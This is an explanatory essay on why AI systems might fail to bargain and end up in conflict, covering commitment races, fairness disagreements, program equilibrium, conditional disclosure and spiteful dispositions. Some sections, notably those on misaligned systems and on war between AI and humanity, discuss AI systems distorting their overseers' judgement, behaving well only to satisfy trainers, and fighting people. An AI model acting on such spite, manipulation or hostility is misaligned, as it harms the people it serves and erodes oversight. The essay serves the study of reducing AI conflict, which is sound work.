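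### When the stakes are hard to divide

A bargaining range doesn't help if no possible outcome falls inside it. If the whole resource must go to either A or B, one side gets 100 and the other gets nothing, and the loser would rather have fought for an expected 40.

Agents can usually reach a deal even when a resource can't be divided. The side that takes it can give the other side 50 units of something else, or they can take turns. They can also draw lots, provided that something binds the loser to accept the result. Fearon reports that Mafia bosses have apparently used lotteries to allocate construction contracts without fighting over them. States could in principle do something similar. Nobody proposed alternating between two kings of Spain in 1870, partly for domestic political reasons. Fearon concludes that when an issue looks indivisible, we should ask what stops the parties from dividing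 it. For an AI system, the obstacle can be an instruction from the people it acts for not to trade away a particular thing.

An appetite for risk can have the same effect as an indivisible stake. Fearon assumes that states do not like gambling with their survival, but AI systems may not share this caution. Suppose A and B each value a share of x units at x²/100, so that all 100 units are worth 100 to each, but 50 units are worth only 25. If each has an even chance of winning everything in a fight, and fighting does each of them harm equivalent to 10, the fight is worth 40 to each. Neither will then accept fewer than about 63 units instead, so no division can satisfy both. A binding lottery for all 100 units, with even odds, still could, because it avoids the harm of fighting and is therefore worth 50 to each.

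### Incompatible commitments

Binding commitments would solve the problem of shifting power, because B could commit to accepting 25 later. But they also let the parties lock in incompatible demands. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes AI systems that can bind themselves before bargaining starts, for example by handing the negotiation to a successor built to follow a fixed rule.

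Suppose A and B each build a successor to divide the 100 units, and that a fight is now more destructive, so each side would lose 30 and expect to end up with 20. Each can lock its successor into demanding 60 or leave it flexible. Two flexible successors split the units evenly, and a flexible one accepts 40 from a locked-in opponent because 40 is better than a fight.

| | B's successor is flexible | B's successor demands 60 |
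|---|---|---|
| A's successor is flexible | A gets 50, B gets 50 | A gets 40, B gets 60 |
| A's successor demands 60 | A gets 60, B gets 40 | A gets 20, B gets 20 |

A and B choose without seeing what the other has done. Let c be the probability A assigns to B having locked in. Locking in is worth 60(1 − c) + 20c to A and staying flexible is worth 50(1 − c) + 40c, so A does better by locking in if c is below one third. B reasons the same way. If each thinks the probability that the other has locked in is below one third, both lock in, and their successors fight.

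Game theorists call this kind of game Chicken, after the contest in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If A visibly commits before B does, B's best reply is to stay flexible and take 40, which leaves A with 60. A would get 50 from an even split and only 40 if B had committed first, so both sides feel pressure to hurry. Kokotajlo (2019) named this situation in *The "Commitment Races" problem* and warned that agents who commit too soon can bring about disaster. He was writing about agents that care only about the consequences of their actions. Such an agent will give in to an existing commitment, however unfairly the other side made it, so the other side can gain by committing first. Kokotajlo called his claims vaguely stated and weakly held when he published them, but a year later he thought the problem was one of the most important to think about.

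An agent can try to protect itself by refusing to find out what the other has committed to. If B expects its commitment to influence A, B has a reason to commit to a high demand. A could remove that reason by visibly blocking news of B's commitments until A is ready to make its own. DiGiovanni includes this option in his model and notes the danger that B might do the same, so that neither side would learn of the other's demand in time to adjust.

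More careful commitments solve the problem in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player can promise to cooperate if and only if the other does. But the players there agree on the outcome they are trying to reach, whereas A and B want different divisions. *Taboo “equilibrium”* (DiGiovanni, 2026) explains why conditional commitments may not be enough for A and B. Suppose B writes a program that demands 60 but backs down if this would clash with A's demand. A can respond with a program that demands 79 from any opponent that backs down in this way and yields only to opponents that do not. B then gets 21, only 1 more than it expects from a fight.

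B may therefore prefer a program that never backs down. If A has written the exploitative program, B gets 60 with a program that firmly demands 60 and 21 with one that backs down. If A has also firmly committed to demanding 60, B gets 20 by being firm and 40 by backing down. If A is firm with probability f and otherwise uses the exploitative program, B does better to be firm when 60(1 − f) + 20f > 21(1 − f) + 40f, which holds when f is below about 0.66. The threshold in the simpler game was one third, so the prospect of exploitation makes B more willing to risk a fight.

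Waiting to see A's program before writing one's own has the same weakness. A may write a program that demands more from anyone who looks first, expecting them to be willing to adjust. Programs that renegotiate after their demands clash can avoid some of this exploitation by refusing to renegotiate with an opponent that raised its demand to exploit them.

Some people expect advanced AI systems to avoid the clash by reasoning alike. If A and B followed exactly the same procedure, A could infer B's choice from its own, and both would pick a fair demand. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni replies that two systems can accept the same theory of rational choice and still model the dispute differently, notice different evidence or take different shortcuts. They may also have learned to bargain against different opponents. He still expects smart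 agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, partly because more opponents will accept fair demands, which makes those demands less risky. But he argues that these arguments do not justify great confidence.

A more optimistic forum post, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, argued that an artificial superintelligence could resist pressure by not simulating its rival until it had made its own commitment. In April 2025 its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, and now claims only that the proposal could stop a small overlap between demands from turning into a disaster. The original advice would not have helped A and B in the table, who fight because both commit without looking at each other.

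Another common suggestion is to ask for a fair share and refuse unfair demands often enough that the other side gains nothing by making them. If A demands 60, B could accept three quarters of the time and fight otherwise. A would then expect 0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 20 = 50, no more than it would get by asking for half, and if B refused slightly more often, A would do worse than by asking for half. This works well if A knows B's policy and responds to it. If A has already committed to its demand without considering B's policy, a quarter of such disputes end in a fight. And if A believes that 60 is its fair share, it will see B's refusals as an attempt to cheat it.

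### Disagreement about what is fair

When two parties are in identical positions, an even split is the obvious fair outcome. But most parties' positions differ, and then reasonable rules for a fair split can lead to different outcomes.

Suppose A and B are dividing 100 units, B can use all of them but A can use only 60, and both get nothing without a deal. The mathematician John Nash proposed choosing the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains. If A gets x, the product is x(100 − x), which is largest at x = 50, so each gets 50. Kalai and Smorodinsky proposed giving each side the same fraction of the most it could get. Here that fraction is 62.5%, so A gets 37.5 of a possible 60 and B gets 62.5 of a possible 100.

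If A could use all 100 units, both rules would give 50 to each. Nash's rule gives the same answer when A can use only 60, because removing options that were not the solution anyway doesn't change the result. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives A less, because the most A could get is now lower. Both rules are defensible. But if A's system demands 50 under the first rule and B's system demands 62.5 under the second, the demands add up to 112.5 and the negotiation fails, although neither side has asked for more than it considers fair.

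In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) tested whether AI systems could run into this problem. They trained pairs of agents on simple games using reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for good results. In the simplest game, both players choose one of two options and get nothing unless their choices match. If both choose the first option, one player gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both choose the second, each gets 2. The first option gives the larger total, but the second is better for the worse-off player. Tossing a coin to choose between the options gives averages of 3 and 1.5, which maximises Nash's product. Neither player can gain by choosing differently from the other, so greed in the usual sense cannot explain a failure here.

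In a second game, a red and a blue agent collected coins on a grid. They could collect some coins only by moving onto them together, which produced the largest total reward but favoured one player. Each could also collect certain other coins alone. An agent that cared about equality would let the disadvantaged player take some of these coins without retaliating. For comparison, the experimenters used a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and an older coin game, which each have one obvious way to cooperate.

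The experimenters trained agents with two methods: Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness, which takes account of how an agent's actions affect what its partner learns, and a form of tit-for-tat. They gave each agent a rule for judging outcomes, such as maximising the total or limiting inequality. The agent cooperated according to this rule and punished partners that seemed to defect. After training, the experimenters paired agents both with their training partners and with strangers. They gave a pair full marks if it did as well as possible by any of the rules used in the experiment, so no pair lost marks merely for preferring one rule to another.

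In the two comparison games, agents typically cooperated with strangers. In the two bargaining games, they did slightly worse with strangers that followed the same rule and much worse with strangers that followed a different one. Agents trained by the first method had no explicit rule, but separate training runs settled on different good outcomes, so agents from different runs failed to coordinate. Developers could therefore create a disagreement about norms without choosing a norm. In the grid game, some tit-for-tat agents mistook a partner's idea of fairness for defection and punished it.

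Stastny and colleagues then gave tit-for-tat agents several acceptable rules instead of one. When such an agent noticed that its partner was following a different rule, it chose again from its own list, and punished only behaviour that no rule on the list could explain. In the matching game, pairs whose lists shared at least one rule came close to the best possible outcomes, and only pairs with no rule in common failed to coordinate. But an agent willing to follow either rule always ended up with the one that a stubborn partner preferred. B was reluctant to write a program that backs down because it would have the same weakness.

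The agents in these experiments were small and knew each other's rewards exactly, and people had written the agents' lists of rules and the procedure for switching between them. Current language models can discuss fairness and propose compromises, so we can't infer from these results how often they would fail. But the experiments show that a disagreement about fairness is enough to ruin a deal even when both sides know all the payoffs.

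Fairness rules can still make failure less likely by ruling out extreme demands. Stastny and colleagues describe two players choosing between an outcome worth 15 to the first and 10 to the second, and another worth 1 to the first and 11 to the second. The second outcome is not best under any impartial rule, so an agent that insisted on it could not plausibly claim to be acting on principle.

### Without the assumption of equilibrium

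Game theorists often predict behaviour by looking for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which each player's strategy is the best reply to what the others actually do. The game between the two successors has three equilibria. In one, A locks in and B stays flexible, and in another they do the reverse. In the third, each independently locks in with probability one third, so both lock in and fight one time in nine.

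DiGiovanni argues that we should not expect AI bargainers to play an equilibrium, because they may be wrong about each other. Suppose A and B each think there is a 20% chance that the other will lock in. Both then lock in, and they fight. If each puts the chance at 40%, both stay flexible and split evenly. Neither case is an equilibrium. In the first, the players would regret locking in, and in the second, each could have got 60 by locking in. But neither player's reasoning is obviously irrational.

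DiGiovanni argues that capable agents have a reason not to predict each other in bargaining, contrary to the usual reply that they will learn to. If B finds out what A has committed to before making its own commitment, B may have to settle for 40 when it could have had 60. As far as he knows, standard arguments for equilibrium don't account for this incentive to remain ignorant.

He also doubts that AI systems could learn enough from the past. A might study how B behaved in earlier negotiations, but those may have involved much lower stakes and laws that both sides could rely on, and B may have changed its mind about other agents since then. He doesn't think A can predict B simply by imagining itself in B's place, either. He thinks it more realistic to expect several groups of rational agents, with similarity helping an agent predict only the members of its own group. People's observed behaviour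 regularly departs from equilibrium even in games much simpler than these.

DiGiovanni proposes instead to treat each AI system as making a decision under uncertainty and ask what it would believe about the others and why. This means studying which outcomes would seem obvious to both sides and what beliefs or strategies competition would favour. He cites Fearon's paper as a good example of this approach. In the private-information example, A's low offer does not depend on equilibrium in any important way, because A only needs to estimate how likely B is to be strong and know that B will take the better of its two options. By contrast, the case for locking in a demand of 60 depends on A's guess about a choice that B is making for the same reasons.

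He also warns against explaining bargaining with phrases such as "B doesn't want to be exploited" or "B reasons as if it moves first", unless we can say what B expects to happen and why. For example, B has no reason to ignore an offer from A to make a failed negotiation less destructive for both, unless B expects to do worse by listening to it. Yet the second phrase might lead us to conclude that B would ignore every offer from A, including this one.

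Dropping the equilibrium assumption makes conflict harder to predict. In a Nash equilibrium of the game between the two successors, they fight at most one time in nine. Without the assumption, they could fight anywhere from never to every time, depending on what A and B believe about each other. DiGiovanni acknowledges that working out such beliefs is hard, and he does not estimate how often they would lead AI systems to fight.

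## Would smarter or better aligned AI systems avoid conflict on their own?

Many deals between A and B failed because one side could not check the other's strength or rely on its promises. Advanced AI systems may have less trouble with both than people do. Allan Dafoe coined the phrase "super-cooperative AGI hypothesis" for the idea that sufficiently advanced AI will be "extremely capable at cooperating with other advanced AIs", according to *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022). (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI with broadly human abilities.) If the hypothesis is true, we may not need to do much about conflict between such systems, because they will solve the problem themselves.

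### Programs that read each other's code

The best evidence for the hypothesis comes from a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which the players are computer programs. Suppose two programs, A and B, get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one cooperates, it gets 0 and the other gets 3. They play only once, so neither can punish the other later.

Now suppose A and B each submit a program to play for them, and each program can read the other's code before it chooses. Tennenholtz studied this game in 2004. One program, CliqueBot, cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both sides submit CliqueBot, they get 2 each. If B submits anything else, A's program defects and B gets at most 1. Neither side can gain by switching to another program, so the pair is a program equilibrium.

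*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one copy of CliqueBot's code makes the other copy defect. Two companies that developed their systems separately therefore could not rely on CliqueBot.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) describes a better program called FairBot, which looks for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof and defects otherwise. If its mathematics is sound, it can't be exploited, because it never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

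Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each seems to be waiting for the other. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. By this theorem, if a formal system can prove "if this statement has a proof, then it is true", it can also prove the statement itself. Take the statement "A's FairBot and B's FairBot both cooperate". If it had a proof, each program would find that the other was going to cooperate and so would cooperate too, which would make the statement true. The formal system can establish this from the two programs' code, so by Löb's theorem it can prove the statement. Both programs find the proof and cooperate. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) gives the same derivation for a FairBot playing against a copy of itself.

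The two FairBots can cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages and use different formal systems. A real program can't search for proofs forever, but FairBots that stop after a fixed amount of searching still cooperate if the limit is high enough. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an overview for mathematicians, describes an automated system that uses Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, to write cooperation proofs for pairs of programs.

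*Math for AI safety* calls the FairBot result a proof of concept. FairBot can be written in a few lines, whereas a modern AI system consists of billions of numbers set by training, so proving how such a system will behave in a negotiation is much harder.

### Revealing information on agreed terms

Transparency could also help with private information. In the earlier example, A offered 40, enough for a weak B, because it thought there was only a 30% chance that B was strong and would hold out for 70. If B could prove its strength, a strong B would do so and A would offer it 70. A could then infer that a silent B was weak. With many levels of strength, the result would be what economists call unravelling: the strongest would reveal themselves first, giving the next strongest a reason to do the same, and so on down.

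Unravelling can fail if the proof reveals too much. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, describe a country that can prove its military strength only by admitting inspectors, who would also discover its weak point. Call this country B and its rival A, and suppose B's weak point is in one of two places. Attacking the right place would gain A 10 and cost B 40, while attacking the wrong one would cost A 20. If A has to guess, it loses 5 on average, so it doesn't attack. If its inspectors find the weak point, it does. A strong B that admitted them would get 70 from the deal but lose 40 in the attack, leaving it with 30, so it does better to keep them out and fight for an expected 70.

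DiGiovanni and Clifton propose conditional disclosure as the solution. Each side hands its decisions to a program or another device that can examine the other side's device before revealing anything. B's device could be set to open its records only if A's device has committed to leave the weak point alone and to give a strong B 75 units and a weak B 45, and otherwise to reveal nothing and fight. Both types of B gain 5. A gets 25 from a strong B and 55 from a weak one, which averages 46, compared with 45 from making the low offer and risking a fight.

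DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that devices of this kind can support any achievable outcome that gives each party at least what it could secure if the others tried to punish it. This includes every deal on the Pareto frontier that meets this condition. They present the theorem as an ideal and say that the necessary abilities are "inaccessible to current systems". The theorem does not determine which of these deals the parties will reach, because A's device could accept only one deal and B's only another.

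Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, the second post in the 2022 series, mentions other methods. Two systems could make copies of themselves, let the copies inspect each other, and receive back only the information needed for a deal. They could also perform a "value handshake" by building a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty, which would solve the earlier problem of shifting power.

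### When work on conflict makes a difference

Clifton and colleagues argue that technical work on conflict is worth doing only if two conditions hold. First, AI systems must sometimes end up in harmful conflicts. Second, intent alignment, which means that a system is trying to do what its overseers want, must be either insufficient or unnecessary for reducing conflict. If alignment would prevent these conflicts and nothing else could, people worried about conflict should work on alignment instead.

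They consider only conflicts that none of the people in charge would endorse after careful reflection. If a government orders its AI system to fight an unjustified war, the problem lies with the government, and making the system better at negotiating won't solve it.

On the first condition, Clifton gives several reasons why capable systems might still fight, including competitive pressure while AI is developing quickly. Suppose A can become transparent only by rebuilding its system, and the delay would reduce its chance of winning a fight from 0.5 to 0.3. Acceptable deals would then give A 20 to 40 units instead of 40 to 60, so A could expect to lose about 20 units by rebuilding. If staying opaque means a 30% chance of a fight that would leave A 10 units worse off than an even split, A would lose only 3 units on average by staying opaque. With the same chance of a fight, A would rebuild only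 if fighting would leave it more than about 67 units worse off. A and B could agree to rebuild at the same time, but each would have to check that the other was doing it, which is hard while both are still opaque.

Early AI systems might also be able to start a destructive conflict before they can design a complete successor or examine an opponent's inner workings. They may then be little better than people at solving problems of information and commitment.

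Some limits on what agents can learn about each other might never disappear. An agent's willingness to fight may depend on so many details that others can discover it only by running computationally demanding simulations of what it would do. Even then, they may be unable to verify that the agent has disclosed the right details. Clifton's example is a pair of complex AI civilisations in the far future, but this verification problem could arise sooner, because an agent could show its opponent one system and use another.

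Transparency doesn't solve the problem of incompatible commitments. If A and B have each built a program that accepts no less than 60 of the 100 units, reading each other's code only lets them see that they are about to fight. Clifton suggests that agents could agree in advance on a further bargaining process to use if their commitments clash, and another if that fails too. This may well help, but the agents could also disagree about the further process.

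Making commitments more credible can even increase the damage if some targets still don't believe them. In the earlier extortion example, Alice gains $1,000 if her target pays and loses $500 if she has to carry out her threat. If she can't commit to the threat, she has little reason to make it. If half her targets believe her commitment and pay, she gains $250 per threat on average and carries out half of her threats. If all of them could verify her commitment, and none had committed to refusing, she would never have to carry one out. Clifton says some of the Center on Long-Term Risk's internal modelling supports this concern, but outsiders can't easily check it.

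These arguments apply to agents that would prefer some deal to a fight. A sufficiently spiteful or unforgiving agent may prefer fighting to any deal its opponent would accept. Clifton thinks such extreme cases are unlikely, but milder spite can still make agreement harder by narrowing the range of deals both sides would accept.

### Conflict between systems that do what their overseers want

Alignment would prevent some conflicts, such as those caused by an AI system becoming spiteful against its developers' wishes. But a system that faithfully serves its overseers can still start a war they would regret.

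Torges, in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, compares the risk of conflict between aligned AI systems to the Cuban Missile Crisis. The American and Soviet governments would both have considered nuclear war a moral catastrophe, but they came close to starting one. Torges thinks greater intelligence on both sides would not have guaranteed a peaceful outcome either. But the crisis ended peacefully, so it is weak evidence about how often such governments, or aligned AI systems, would fail to avoid conflict.

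Clifton and colleagues argue that two things must go wrong before an aligned system starts a conflict of this kind. The system must lack some cooperative ability or misunderstand what its overseers want, and consulting them must fail to prevent the conflict. Consultation is an important safeguard because a system that is trying to do what people want should check with them before doing anything irreversible.

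It could still fail in several ways. The overseers may have locked in a design that cannot disclose information or make binding promises, which leaves them with poor options once a dispute begins. The AI system may have unintentionally distorted their judgement, perhaps through months of one-sided advice. A catastrophe could also leave them unable to intervene while the system acts on a mistaken idea of what they want.

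People in a dispute often assume that anything the other side gains must come at their own expense, even when both could gain. Psychologists call this the fixed-pie error. Clifton warns that an AI system learning a person's values from their behaviour could mistake this error for spite, and might then reject deals the person would have wanted it to accept. The system also needs to know how bad its overseers think a particular war would be, and how they would want to reason about a bargaining problem they have never faced.

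### If alignment fails

People may still be able to make a misaligned system less dangerous. Clifton and colleagues think a coarse change, such as making the system less spiteful, might last even if we fail to give it the goals we want. They admit that steering such a system's behaviour in a conflict seems difficult, and they have little hope of teaching it to reason carefully about commitments, for example.

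Clifton and colleagues' argument depends on when a system's goals form. At some point in training, a system may start to behave well only because it understands how its trainers score it. Its goals may have formed before then, while training could still shape them. We may be unable to predict those goals precisely, but we can avoid training conditions that reward harming others. Their analogy is human evolution. Someone watching it might not have predicted exactly what people would come to value, but could have predicted that they would sometimes want to help or harm one another.

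The argument would not apply to goals that a system acquired after it had learned to please its trainers. Spite is most dangerous if it extends to every opponent, and a system might learn to harm only the rivals it met in training. But avoiding such training conditions may take little effort, and it could prevent outcomes worse than extinction even if alignment fails. Clifton and colleagues conclude that some AI safety work should focus on conflict, though they concede that alignment research might still be the better way to reduce it.

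### Should developers settle the problem first?

Torges thinks we can't safely leave bargaining problems to AI systems, partly because different companies will develop the systems separately. A system from one company may then bargain badly with a system from another, much as the agents trained by Stastny and colleagues did with unfamiliar agents that followed a different rule.

Torges finds a parallel in the ultimatum game, in which one person proposes how to divide some money and both get nothing if the other refuses. In one set of studies, average offers from Western university students were usually between 42 and 48%, while averages in fifteen small-scale societies ranged from 25 to 57%. Most studies that paired people from different cultures found less cooperation than within a single culture. Torges considers this only weak evidence, because people may simply have distrusted strangers.

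The systems could try to agree on a standard of fairness, but this creates another bargaining problem. In the earlier example, one reasonable rule gave A 50 units and another gave it 37.5, so A and B would be disputing 12.5 units when they chose between the rules. If they look for a fair way to choose, each will prefer a method that favours its own rule. Torges calls this "incompatibility problems all the way down". He allows that systems might reason their way to a compromise both can accept, but sees no guarantee that training will produce systems that do.

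He argues that developers are in a better position because they know less about who will benefit. Suppose two companies must choose between two training standards. One would give the first company 60 units and the second 40, and the other would do the reverse. If they choose different standards, their systems will fight and each company will get 20. If the companies know which standard favours whom, they face a hard bargaining problem. If each thinks either standard is equally likely to favour it, each company expects 50 units on average from either one, and they only have to pick the same one.

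I think this is a good argument for acting early, but it depends on companies understanding the danger well enough to act while not knowing which standard would favour them, and they could easily find out. A company that later discovered it had agreed to a standard that disadvantaged it could also train its next system differently and hold out for a change to the standard. Torges notes that repeated releases create this incentive.

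Developers could coordinate by building one system together or by making their separate systems compatible. To make them compatible, they could agree on training environments, instructions for the people who oversee the systems, or guidelines for high-stakes negotiations.

Torges tends to prefer a joint system because it would remove the need for the developers' AI systems to bargain with each other. It would also end the race between the developers and make it harder for them to back out. But the developers would have to agree on how one system should serve people with conflicting aims, and pooling their resources might speed up AI development.

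Compatible systems seem easier to arrange than a joint project. Once both companies have adopted a standard, neither gains by abandoning it alone, so the standard needs little enforcement. A joint project would require combining two organisations and governing the result. Torges knows of no case in which organisations merged or built a single system to solve a coordination problem of this kind, though many have agreed on common standards. He expects a joint system only if a small number of private developers understand and care about the stakes, and thinks competing national projects may be far more reluctant.

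Competing companies may not even build compatible systems. If one company is clearly ahead, the other can adopt its standard, but in a close race each may settle on a standard before it knows what the other has chosen. Torges suggests letting different companies' systems interact in joint tournaments, or requiring developers to test new systems against existing ones. Requiring these tests could make the race worse, because the first company to release a system would set the standard for everyone else.

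### War between AI and humanity

The optimistic case is weaker when one of the parties is human. A person has no source code to show, so an AI system can't verify how that person will behave. Goldstein argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that the usual causes of war would be especially strong between people and AI systems that have goals in conflict with ours, can reason strategically, and have roughly human-level power. A far more powerful system would have little or no reason to bargain with us.

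Goldstein uses the same bargaining model as in the dispute between A and B. He argues first that the two sides are likely to disagree about who would win. Scores on AI tests don't measure the odds of winning a war, and neither side would have experience of such a war or its weapons. For example, a biological weapon might have no effect on an AI system. People also have little insight into how AI systems will pursue their goals.

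Goldstein recognises that a hard prediction doesn't have to cause disagreement, because both sides could be equally unsure. But he expects AI systems and people to analyse evidence differently, and he thinks many people will be overconfident. In the dispute over 100 units, if people were certain they would win, a deal would be possible only if the AI system put its own chances at 20% or lower.

Goldstein also expects large shifts in power. AI systems may improve steadily as developers use more data and computing power, gain some abilities suddenly, and eventually speed up their own improvement. People would then be losing power relative to AI systems, which would give them a reason to start a preventive war. Goldstein considers sudden gains especially dangerous because he cites work by Fearon suggesting that bargaining can often prevent war if power shifts gradually.

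Some agreements would themselves shift power. An AI system becomes stronger if people let it improve itself and weaker if it accepts an off switch. Even a compromise that allows only a little self-improvement gives the system slightly more power to demand better terms later.

Goldstein thinks a war between humans and AI systems would also be hard to limit. Human enemies sometimes limit a war by observing conspicuous boundaries, such as a coastline or the distinction between nuclear and conventional weapons. In his example, each side gets a payoff of 0.4 from a limited war and 0.1 from a total war. If only one side holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Each side therefore does better by holding back only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do so. Shared boundaries can create that confidence, but AI systems may have no civilians or territory that humans could spare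 in return, and their data centres may be inside human cities.

His proposals include measuring militarily relevant abilities better, capping AI progress, trading with AI systems, and giving them political rights or even a territory such as Antarctica. He also suggests building AI systems with very different designs, so that they would struggle to unite against people. We can't fully follow both this advice and Torges's proposal to make systems compatible so that they don't fight each other. The better choice depends on whether we are more worried about AI systems fighting each other or joining forces against us.

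Goldstein finds a "significant chance" of war but gives no number. His strongest arguments are about sudden changes in power and the lack of shared limits. His argument from uncertainty is weaker, because each side could also respond to uncertainty with caution. If AI systems pass through human-level power quickly, his analysis may apply for only a short time, though that quick rise would also be the kind of sudden shift in power he fears.

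### Will a superintelligence need our advice?

A natural objection to this work is that a superintelligence will understand bargaining far better than we do. Advice based on our simple models might be useless to it, and building in a bad rule might even do harm. An aligned system could also do in days research that would take us years.

Clifton and colleagues partly accept this. They recommend postponing questions that AI assistants will be able to answer, and prioritizing work on how to use those assistants well. But they reply that early decisions can limit what a smarter system can do later. A less capable predecessor, or a government afraid of losing a race, might have made a binding commitment that a superintelligence can't undo just by understanding why it was a mistake.

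They therefore propose a manual for the people who oversee aligned AI systems. Its advice might include discouraging hasty commitments and keeping early systems from reasoning about distant superintelligences at all. Clifton describes the goal as getting the first systems and their overseers into a "basin of attraction of good bargaining". We wouldn't have to solve every problem in advance, as long as they reasoned well enough to keep improving and avoided irreversible mistakes.

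I find this reply convincing for irreversible commitments, but it gives us little reason to work out detailed theories of fairness now. If early systems can delay such commitments until they are wiser, most of what we might teach them can wait. The case for acting early therefore depends on how soon someone will make an irreversible decision and whether our advice would improve it.

We could get more evidence on who is right by pairing AI systems from different companies and comparing their bargaining failures with those of systems paired with their own copies. If the difference shrank as the systems became more capable, without anyone training them to be compatible, that would strengthen the optimists' case. If it persisted, that would support Torges.

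We could also give a system a rigid bargaining rule early in training and see whether it abandons the rule as it becomes more capable. If it kept the rule even when doing so made everyone worse off, that would support the argument from path dependence. To test whether transparency will arrive in time, we could check whether one large AI system can verify another's commitments with reasonable effort before either could do great damage in a fight.

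These tests would involve much lower stakes than the conflicts that matter most. A system that gives way over a small sum might not give way when its survival depends on the result, and a system that refuses a bad deal in a game might accept one to avoid a war.

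## Which dispositions make conflict more harmful, and where do they come from?

In the dispute over 100 units, A and B each want as much as possible for themselves and don't care what the other gets. Many people also care about what others get, and some would give something up to see a rival lose. An AI system with hostile preferences could turn down deals that a purely selfish system would accept, and could do more damage once a fight began.

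### Five dispositions

Spite is a preference for frustrating others, even when doing so leaves oneself worse off. A spiteful agent might want to harm everyone, or only the members of a particular group. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) includes in spite preferences that apply only under some conditions.

Vengefulness is spite towards those who seem to have wronged the agent. It makes conflicts harder to end, because a vengeful agent keeps retaliating after it has stopped benefiting from doing so. Punitiveness is a tendency to punish wrongdoers disproportionately, or to recommend that others do. A punitive agent may want harsh treatment even for an offence against a stranger. Punitiveness can turn a minor violation into a major conflict.

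Sadism is the enjoyment of others' suffering. *What is malevolence?*, a forum post on harmful personality traits, distinguishes it from spite, because a sadist need not give up anything for the pleasure and spite can be satisfied without anyone suffering. For example, burning the paperclips of a rival who loves them could satisfy a spiteful agent, but it would not satisfy a sadist unless the rival suffered. Sadism matters most for s-risks because it gives an agent a reason to create suffering even without a dispute.

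Risk-seeking is a preference for a gamble over a certain outcome that is equally good on average. It can rule out a deal even without ill will, as in the earlier example of two agents that would each rather fight than accept fewer than about 63 of the 100 units. Macé and colleagues also mention an excessive concern for honour or status, which could lead an agent to fight over something of little material value.

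### What spite does to the dispute over 100 units

Suppose A and B each value their own share minus s times the other's share. If s is 0, they are selfish. If s is 0.5, each would give up 1 unit to make the other lose more than 2 units.

A fight leaves each side with 40 units on average, which is now worth 40 − 40s to each. A deal that gives A x units and B the remaining 100 − x is worth x − s(100 − x) to A. The deal is at least as good for A as a fight if x is at least (40 + 60s)/(1 + s), and B needs the same minimum.

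| Spite (s) | Smallest share each accepts | Deals both accept, as A's share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40 to 60 |
| 0.5 | 46.7 | 46.7 to 53.3 |
| 1 | 50 | 50 only |
| 2 | 53.3 | none |

Mild spite therefore removes two thirds of the bargaining range, and at s = 1 only the even split remains. An agent with s = 1 cares only about the difference between the two shares. Each side loses 10 in a fight, so the average difference stays the same and the agent doesn't see the destruction as a loss. If fights were more destructive and each side lost 30, selfish agents would accept any division between 20 and 80, but agents with s = 1 would still accept only an even split.

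If only B is spiteful, a deal is still possible. When A's spite is 0 and B's is 1, A needs at least 40 and B needs at least 50, so A can get between 40 and 50. More generally, if A's spite is s and B's is t, a deal is possible whenever s × t is at most 1. So in this example a selfish agent can settle with even a very spiteful one, though on poor terms.

Spite can also make an agent take more risks in bargaining. In the earlier example of private information, a low offer gained A 30 compared with a generous one if B accepted, and lost it 20 if B fought. A therefore made the low offer whenever it thought the chance that B was strong was below 60%. If A has s = 0.5, its gain when B accepts rises to 45, because B gets 30 less and A counts half of that as a benefit to itself. A's loss if B fights is still 20, because a strong B expects 70 whether it fights or accepts the generous offer. A will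 now make the low offer whenever it thinks the chance that B is strong is below about 69%.

Macé and colleagues add that spite could stop aligned AI systems from allying with one another, which they might need to do to deter misaligned ones.

### Punishment that deters

Since some readiness to punish supports cooperation, the aim is to keep enough punishment to deter violations without the excess.

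Suppose B can gain 10 by breaking an agreement, and A detects violations half the time. Any penalty above 20 makes breaking the agreement unprofitable on average. A may want some margin in case it underestimated B's gain, but a penalty of 200 would hardly deter B any better than one of 30. If A wrongly accuses B, the larger penalty does far more damage and gives B more reason to strike back.

Longer punishments also make mistakes more harmful. Suppose A has a 1% chance in each round of mistaking cooperation for betrayal. If A responds to any apparent betrayal by never cooperating again, it has a 63% chance of ending the relationship by mistake within 100 rounds. If A stops cooperating for only one round, it wrongly punishes B in about 1% of rounds.

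Training may not correct excessive punishments. Macé and colleagues give the example of agents that learn to cooperate because each would punish a betrayal forever. Neither betrays the other in training, so neither carries out the punishment, and training doesn't select against its severity. The agents would look peaceful until a misunderstanding after deployment triggered the punishment.

People often take revenge for reasons other than deterrence. Macé and colleagues cite a 2019 review of research on revenge, which found that people choose punishments more to fit the offence than to prevent future harm. In economic games, people also take revenge on partners they know they will never meet again. A general habit of taking revenge could still discourage others from starting trouble. Similarly, an AI system that punishes someone at a loss to itself isn't necessarily spiteful, since it may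 be following a policy that usually deters violations.

### How competition can select for spite

Training can reward spite if it scores agents by rank. Suppose an action lowers agent A's score by 1 point and its rival's by 5. A learns to avoid the action if it is rewarded for its own score, but learns to take it if training keeps whichever agent finishes ahead. Zero-sum games create a similar problem, because "win more" and "make the other side lose more" lead to the same behaviour. A developer watching the agent play could not tell which goal it had learned.

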